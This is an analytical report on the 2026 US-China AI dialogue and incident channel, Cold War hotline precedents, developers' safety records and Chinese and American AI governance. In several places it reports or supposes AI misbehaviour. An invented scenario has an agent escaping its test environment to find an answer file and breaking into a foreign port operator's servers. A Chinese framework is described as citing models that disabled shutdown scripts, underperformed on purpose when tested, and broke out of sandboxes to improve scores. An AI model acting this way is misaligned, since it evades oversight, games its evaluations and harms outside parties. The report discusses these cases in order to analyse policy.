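Human oversight should be the easiest part of the compact to agree on. Xi said at the White House in September that AI must always remain under human control, and the US accepted human control over nuclear decisions in 2024. Disclosure of incidents could build on the channel between Washington and Beijing. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because China would have to open its developers to outside examination and the Trump administration would have to accept an international role in work that Kratsios wanted to leave to each country. Britain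 could avoid the problem by letting every government choose its own inspectors, but then other countries would learn little from the results.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British regulation would therefore depend partly on Washington and Beijing. If either delays the compact, new duties under British law may come later, even for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

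## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September to December 2026

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an AI incident channel for warning each other about serious incidents involving AI systems. Their trade negotiators did the preparatory work for both. By mid-November the two governments had publicly said little about the channel except that it would exist, and they had not announced any role in it for the companies that build the models.

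### The New York meeting

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in New York on Sunday 20 September for a round of those talks. The state news agency Xinhua's report had one sentence on AI, at the end. China Daily carried the report as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

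According to The Straits Times, Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that the risks under discussion included agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the talks covered accidents at the developers as well as the non-state groups Bessent had worried about in May.

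US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, as did Taiwan's United Daily News. The ministry was probably counting from May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start their own dialogue. The leadership of the Chinese delegation had also changed, from a foreign ministry official in 2024 to the trade team in 2026. Restarting the count spared Trump from appearing to revive a Biden project.

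### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House. The White House then published a list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two lists' passages on AI compare as follows.

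| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
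| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | Nothing |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators must have worked from a common draft, with each government using its own name for the technology. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese ministry recorded an agreement to create it. "By November" would also have allowed an earlier meeting.

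The two governments disagree over the new American term for AI, "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Asked about the wording, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. The ministry did not adopt the term and continued to use "AI". The dispute over the name may do little harm, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI. A bigger problem is that the White House applied the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. It is therefore unclear whether the agreement would cover, for example, an American alert about software that steers a drone.

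Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other. The governments also did not name the agencies that would run the channel.

The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want the two countries to open up their AI work to each other, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. A country can report an accident without sharing research, but the report still reveals something about what a model can do, so Trump may want each report to contain as little as possible.

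*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios set another limit, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At the Security Council that same week, Yoshua Bengio had asked for a common definition of an incident. Such a definition would fit within Kratsios's limit if the United States and China were the only countries to adopt it.

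### What each side wanted from November

The most detailed description of Chinese aims came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told it that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that they would begin by defining terms, such as what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

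They would then agree on which events to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted AI to be part of a wider set of exchanges in which more countries could give their views. This matches Beijing's long-standing preference for multilateral forums and is the proposal Kratsios would be most likely to resist.

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described a direct channel through which either government could quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models.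 VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

Both agendas cover notification, but the Chinese public summary did not mention testing unreleased models. Bessent's phrase about a country's own models also raises a problem that his speech did not address. If criminals in a third country downloaded Kimi K3 and used it to attack an American hospital, the model would be Chinese, but Moonshot would have no way of knowing about the attack. A rule that makes each government answer for its own companies' models therefore works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones.

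### The Shenzhen meeting and the promise on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

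The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This promise is potentially far broader than the agreement Xi reached with Biden in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

How much broader the agreement is depends on whether it covers military decisions in general or only major military actions, since Bessent's sentence mentioned both. A drone's choice between two vehicles is a military decision, but few commanders would call the strike a major military action. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he used the narrower version later in the interview, saying that no major operation should begin without human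 involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asked whether it would be enough for an officer to approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

No written statement after the talks included the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese account of the meeting refers to human control of AI without mentioning armed forces. The only public evidence of a military agreement is therefore Bessent's description of it. He probably did not invent it, since he was with Trump in Shenzhen and Chinese diplomats have told the UN that humans should make the final decision on the use of weapons. But he may well have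 made a general remark by Xi sound like a firmer commitment.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wanted AI so it could decide faster than its opponents. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendation. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision, which would seem to satisfy Bessent's wording.

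### Whether the November exchange took place

It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. In September, The Korea Times assumed in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that the promise referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. That now looks unlikely, because on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

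United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for the meeting. It said officials were preparing the meeting as part of the trade consultations and had discussed the agenda and participants in person and online. The newspaper did not name a venue or the members of either delegation. It is uncertain whether the meeting went ahead and, if it did, who attended and what they agreed.

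The two governments let a similar promise lapse when they did not hold the second round of the Geneva talks. This time, the presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them another opportunity to follow through.

### What a working channel needs

Setting up a secure line between two capitals is easier than agreeing on what to send through it and who is responsible for sending it. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

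| What the channel needs | Why | Public position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | So that both sides report the same kinds of event | None; Bessent spoke in September of threats to national security |
| A threshold | So that officials neither flood the line nor wait for a disaster | "Serious", without a measure |
| Named offices | So that a message reaches someone with authority at any hour | None; Bessent and He lead the dialogue |
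| A duty on companies to report | Because officials may not know of an accident inside a developer | None stated |
| A rule on what happens next | So that the receiving side checks the facts before it reacts | None stated |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the same gaps in staffing, alert thresholds and follow-up two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments have agreed on a bilateral channel for sharing news of incidents. They may have agreed on more in private, but a duty on companies would be hard to keep private because the companies would have to know about it.

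The reporting threshold is the hardest of these to write. A rule based on damage would be simple, but reports would come too late, because the channel is meant to let each side explain an event before the other misreads it. A rule based on behaviour, such as reporting any agent that leaves its test environment, would give earlier warning, but it would also cover near misses that developers and security officials would rather keep secret. One compromise would be to report any agent that enters a computer system in the other country, whatever it does there.

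Existing law helps only a little with the duty to report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too slow to prevent a misunderstanding between two armed powers, and the report goes to the state rather than the federal government. California still interests the Chinese side. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first in building trust and a set of rules. A state cannot warn Beijing on behalf of the United States, but it can make sure that the company has told someone in government.

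### An invented incident

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model. At 10 pm on a Friday in San Francisco, one of its agents gets out of the test environment to look for an answer file and enters the servers of a freight company in Ningbo, where it is 2 pm on Saturday. The company schedules ships for one of the world's busiest ports.

By Saturday evening in Ningbo, the company's engineers have traced the intruder to an American data centre and told the authorities. Chinese officials now have evidence of a fast, skilful attack from the United States on a port. It is before dawn in San Francisco, and nobody there has noticed anything.

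An engineer sees the odd traffic on Saturday morning and at first thinks it is a fault in the test. By noon the developer knows what has happened. Its lawyers are reluctant to admit that the company entered a foreign computer without permission, and its managers do not want competitors to hear about the model. Neither government has announced a rule requiring the company to tell Washington, so it could wait until Monday to pass the message on.

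If the company does call, it has to choose an agency. Its usual contacts are at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, but the Treasury leads the dialogue with China and CISA deals with cyberattacks. Even if CAISI passes the message on quickly, officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. With the port still working and no one hurt, a cautious official could reasonably wait for more facts, although the Chinese government needs the explanation most when few facts are known.

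The message could also be delayed after it arrives, because He Lifeng's staff negotiate tariffs, while the people weighing a response probably work for the security services or the army. A useful alert would include the time the intrusion began, the addresses it came from and the systems the agent entered, so that the freight company could compare them with its own records. Beijing might also ask for the agent's full log, but the developer would have good reason to refuse, because the log could help a competitor copy the model. No rule requires the Chinese side to hold off retaliating while it checks.

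A Chinese developer in the same position would have even more reason to keep quiet. If it were running the test on rented chips in Malaysia, reporting honestly would mean telling the US government where it gets its computing power, days or weeks after Washington had tightened its rules on such rentals. If the developer had trained its model on Claude's answers, the records might show that too. Chinese companies would be more willing to report if their government could pass on the technical facts without naming the developer, and if Washington promised not to use an alert as evidence for sanctions. Neither government has publicly proposed such a promise.

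### The 1963 hotline and the calls nobody answered

Berkowitz reported that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline was a teleprinter link that carried only text. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

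The 1963 hotline agreement did not define an emergency, but the hotline was still useful. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*, a US ship under attack in the eastern Mediterranean. He was explaining an action that the Soviets could see and might misread, and the main purpose of an AI incident channel is to allow such explanations. This supports the view that two governments can open a line before writing detailed rules.

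In 1971, eight years after agreeing to set up a hotline, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon would also try to make it harmless. The 1971 agreement therefore defined an incident, set a threshold for reporting it and specified what to do next. The US-China AI agreement of September 2026 is closer to the 1963 hotline agreement, though the latter also specified the equipment and the cable route.

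The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because companies own the AI systems. An American president would have learned of a nuclear accident from the armed forces, which had to report it, but may learn of an AI accident only if a company chooses to report it. AI is also changing much faster than nuclear weapons did, so the two governments may not have eight years to write a definition, and they would have to revise it as models changed.

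China's record with crisis lines is less encouraging than Moscow's. The Straits Times recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In both cases the calls failed because Chinese leaders were angry or had not yet decided what to say, and treated answering as a concession, not because of the equipment.

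An AI channel might avoid part of this difficulty if it carried written notices. A notice can be useful even without a reply, because engineers can check the facts in it. The channel would help less when the Americans had a question, such as whether an attack from China was deliberate.

The two countries' armed forces are also trying to improve their own lines of communication. At the September summit they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to United Daily News, defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss additional channels, and officers held talks on safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit. Such contacts have tended to stop when relations were bad, as in 2022. The AI channel has a similar weakness, since trade officials prepared it and the two countries' trade truce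 runs only until January 2027.

### Chips, developers and the prospects for the channel

Neither government mentioned chips when it described the AI dialogue. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended leaving advanced chip exports to separate meetings, which he said might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This separation has held so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still received Trump warmly and promised more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

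The AI dialogue and the chip restrictions are less separate than they look, because the same people handle both. Bessent leads the dialogue, and his department helped write the new chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Chinese officials who hear his views on reporting accidents also know him as one of the people limiting their access to computing power. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said both that the two countries could develop safeguards together and that the chip restrictions would stay. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, said the US seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which fairly describes Bessent's stated policy.

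The developers have no stated role in either the dialogue or the channel. Jensen Huang attended the Beijing and Washington summits as Nvidia's chief executive, but Nvidia is a chipmaker, not a frontier developer. Bessent usually presents the American developers as a defence, although the accidents that made the channel seem urgent happened at those companies. On 20 November he called them "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

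Supporters of the channel expect modest results at first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, considered the New York meeting a success because the two sides had promised to keep talking, but expected substance only after they had built some trust. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts might make relations more stable than summits alone could. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called a hotline a step in the right direction but warned that without shared criteria, either side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

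Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow the talks. If so, a strong Chinese model could make him less willing. Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. He thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Manoj Harjani of RSIS in Singapore doubted that the two governments would use the system effectively and expected it to do little to slow the competition between companies. The first doubt is more serious, because the channel was a warning system and never a way to slow competition. A warning system that both sides hesitate to use can be worse than none, since a government may take silence to mean that an attack was deliberate.

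Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the companies' duties into the talks without making the companies participants, and it fits Bessent's plan to compare testing methods. Beijing already has rules that developers must follow before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, while Washington relies on voluntary tests. American officials would therefore have to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how much of their testing methods they would let China see.

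## Why US developers speak publicly about catastrophic risk and Chinese developers rarely do

In September 2026 Reuters observed that the heads of China's leading AI developers had rarely warned the public that their systems might deceive people, escape control or cause a catastrophe (The Standard, 2026). CNBC asked Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent about Silicon Valley's warnings that month, and all five declined to comment, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*.

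The American warnings had become blunt. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believed it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

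American executives disagree about catastrophic risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced himself from the call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the doomsday predictions made-up nonsense. The contrast in public warnings is therefore mainly between a few American developers, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, and nearly everyone else. It still matters for diplomacy, because a foreign official cannot tell whether a silent company sees no danger, has dealt with it or is not allowed to discuss it.

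### Exceptions in China

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai came closest to speaking publicly about catastrophic risk in August 2026, when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as the reason. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that attended the Bletchley summit, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people changed the model once they had the weights. But the company mostly presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, and it warned about people misusing the model without suggesting that the model might act against human wishes.

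A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, was franker in a personal blog post on 13 September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, and expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He feared a future in which a few technology companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had only weak versions. He cut short his description of a better, communist future because he worried about the censors. Irene Zhang translated the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

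The most developed Chinese safety framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory based them on what it calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The framework resembles the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, but it does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

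Chinese researchers are also publishing more on the subject. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of China's ten leading developers had published any safety evaluation results with a model release over the previous year.

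Chinese developers rarely tell the public what they fear could happen if their safety work failed, but some have taken practical steps. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a new safety department at ByteDance, Moonshot's limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their tasks. *AI Safety in China #26* noted that thirteen Chinese companies had also signed safety commitments on AI agents through the AI Industry Alliance.

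### How the companies' safety disclosures compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks, publishes the most detailed comparison of the companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven researchers reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. They graded each company from A+ to F against a fixed standard, not against its competitors, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table leaves out two of the six areas.

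| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | D | F |
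| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- | F |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials measuring how much a model helps a person do harm, and testing by outsiders. "Information sharing" includes publishing the instructions given to a model, reporting incidents, and supporting safety regulation. "Current harms" covers how models behave on standard safety tests, privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content, and military use.

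The index favours companies that speak publicly, giving them credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do careful work in private and still score badly. However, the reviewers were not all Western, and included Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who warned the Security Council about extinction in 2023. All three Chinese companies also received an F in risk assessment, which is hard to attribute to the questionnaire alone because any of them could have published its test results.

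Nationality explains only part of the ranking. Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI overall, and higher than Meta on current harms. The reviewers attributed the two Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own safety leadership.

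Z.ai had still not published a safety framework 16 months after the deadline in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one and since updated it. Some of these lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta kept their promises to publish a framework, unlike Z.ai, which broke its own. The institute reported that the four American companies had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Outsiders know about these changes only because they can compare the old texts with the new ones.

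### How China governs its developers

Most of a Chinese developer's legal duties begin when it offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in the Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Before launch, the company may have to complete a security assessment and file details of the service with the authorities. Regulators can inspect its algorithms, training data and data-labelling methods. After launch, the company has to moderate content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

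By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services and registered another 435 applications or features, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business news site. In practice, a filing gives officials a company to hold responsible and a chance to set conditions before the public can use the product, although it is not formally a licence.

Officials designed these rules mainly for political and social risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers do not want AI to fake videos of leaders, say the wrong thing about Tiananmen Square or make users psychologically dependent. A company launching a chatbot in China therefore has to prepare it for questions about Tiananmen. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, the law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical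 or biological weapons, so a company may never check for this.

The rules also fit open-weight models poorly. Zhao noted that publishing weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. If so, the rules give the least coverage to open-weight release, which Chinese developers use more than any other form and cannot undo.

In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, and a proposed cybercrime law would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code.

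China's fullest official account of the dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. The first version, from 2024, mentioned that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the second version, from 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

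TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, moved from future dangers to things that had already happened. It described models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The framework also warned that AI was starting to improve itself and might develop faster than people could foresee or control.

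TC260 divided the risks into three groups: faults in AI systems, harm from how people use them, and wider effects on society, including loss of control. It criticised closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove those safeguards. The committee also listed export controls as a risk to AI safety because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. That entry shows that China's grievances over technology appear even in its technical documents, and American officials would be unlikely to accept it.

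TC260's framework is guidance that asks developers to check safety during training, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe that training inside a laboratory. The committee also calls AI innovation the "first priority". The Carnegie Endowment described the previous version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, which is more accurate than calling it "regulation".

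It is less clear how worried China's leaders are. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes Xi's July 2026 remarks about losing control of AI as apparently his first in public, but leaves open whether he meant the problem that safety researchers study. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a leading state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to arise soon.

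Even so, Chinese officials now speak more openly than Chinese companies about AI escaping control. In the US, company leaders raise the subject and the president mocks it.

### How the US governs its developers, and the Pentagon dispute

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the government relies on voluntary commitments, older consumer-protection law and technical guidance. An executive order of June 2026 started a classified process for evaluating models' hacking skills, but participation is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. No single agency decides whether a company may release a model.

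The US government can still intervene abruptly, as it did with its June order on Anthropic's models. The government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol, according to the Future of Life Institute. American developers have few fixed duties, but they cannot be sure what the government will do next.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer opposing the government. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, and the company gave up the contract. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work.

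Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

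Anthropic does not oppose military AI, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Requiring a human to make the final decision is a much weaker limit than the public might expect from a company that fought the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

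Anthropic refused the US government, lost business, and won at least one ruling that the government had punished it for speaking. US officials have accused leading Chinese companies of working with the Chinese military, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. If either company objected to a military use of its models, it could not count on a court or a free press to protect it. This difference in protection also affects what executives say about their products' dangers.

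### Five explanations for speech and silence

Some American developers warned about catastrophic risk before they had anything to sell or at personal sacrifice, which suggests that they sincerely believed in the danger. In 2015, years before OpenAI had a commercial product, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2026, safety researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind and then warned the public, which is hard to explain as marketing. Irene Zhang argues that Chinese analysts underestimate this conviction because they look for explanations in company finances and opinion polls.

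Belief also helps explain why Meta and Anthropic, both American, talk so differently about catastrophic risk. It explains the companies' conduct less well. The leading companies weakened their pledges to pause as their products improved, although people who thought those products might kill everyone would be expected to strengthen such pledges.

Many Chinese observers prefer a commercial explanation. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for restraint were also buying more computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. Expensive safety rules would also favour them over startups. If this explanation is right, companies with large closed models should speak about catastrophic risk the most and those that depend on open models the least, whatever their nationality. This fits quite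 well, since Anthropic and OpenAI speak about it more than Hugging Face, Nvidia and the Chinese developers do.

But commercial interest does not explain why an employee would give a 10% chance of human extinction shortly before the company sells shares, or why there would be a fight with the Pentagon. A company acting on commercial interest would be expected to give a moderate warning and call for a rule its competitors cannot meet. Zhao adds that a shortage of money can push a developer to release models faster to show growth or to train less to save on computing, so financial pressure cannot by itself explain the calls for a slowdown.

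The Chinese state limits what its companies can say and where their staff can go. Since early 2026 it has required some founders, executives and researchers at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that in mid-September the government introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to China's industrial or technological security. Later that month, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission.

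These limits help explain Chinese developers' absence from foreign conferences but do not fully explain their silence about catastrophic risk. Amodei addressed the Security Council by video, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek could have done the same. Xi and the cyberspace regulator have both raised the subject, so it is not forbidden. But China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed the American warnings as fearmongering, so the risk for a Chinese founder in September was that agreeing with Amodei would have meant siding with a hostile American company against his own government.

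Channing Lee argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chinese developers worry most about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, because one violation can endanger their business. They have little reason to give officials another worry by raising catastrophic risk.

Chinese models also trail American ones, so their makers may have less to fear. Li Yong, a finance researcher quoted by Huxiu, thinks this is why companies and regulators in China focus on present problems such as illegal content and data security. If he is right, Chinese developers will probably speak up more about catastrophic risk as their models improve. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, which it said had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test.

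Whether developers warn publicly about catastrophe depends less on what their models can do now than on what they expect later models to do. American developers have been giving such warnings for years, and Chinese models are only months behind, so the capability gap does not easily explain why Chinese developers rarely give them. When Anthropic's Jack Clark addressed the UN Security Council in 2023, the company's best model was far weaker than the ones DeepSeek and Moonshot publish today. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British government test environment in August 2026.

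Chan's account of those expectations is more convincing. American developers think AI may soon speed up its own development until people can no longer control it. Chinese developers are also working on AI that speeds up its own development, but they are short of computing power and so believe loss of control is still far away. Many people in China also trust the state to deal with a rogue system by cutting the power and the internet, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). That might work on a model in a Chinese data centre, but it would not stop a copy of Kimi running on a server in Brazil.

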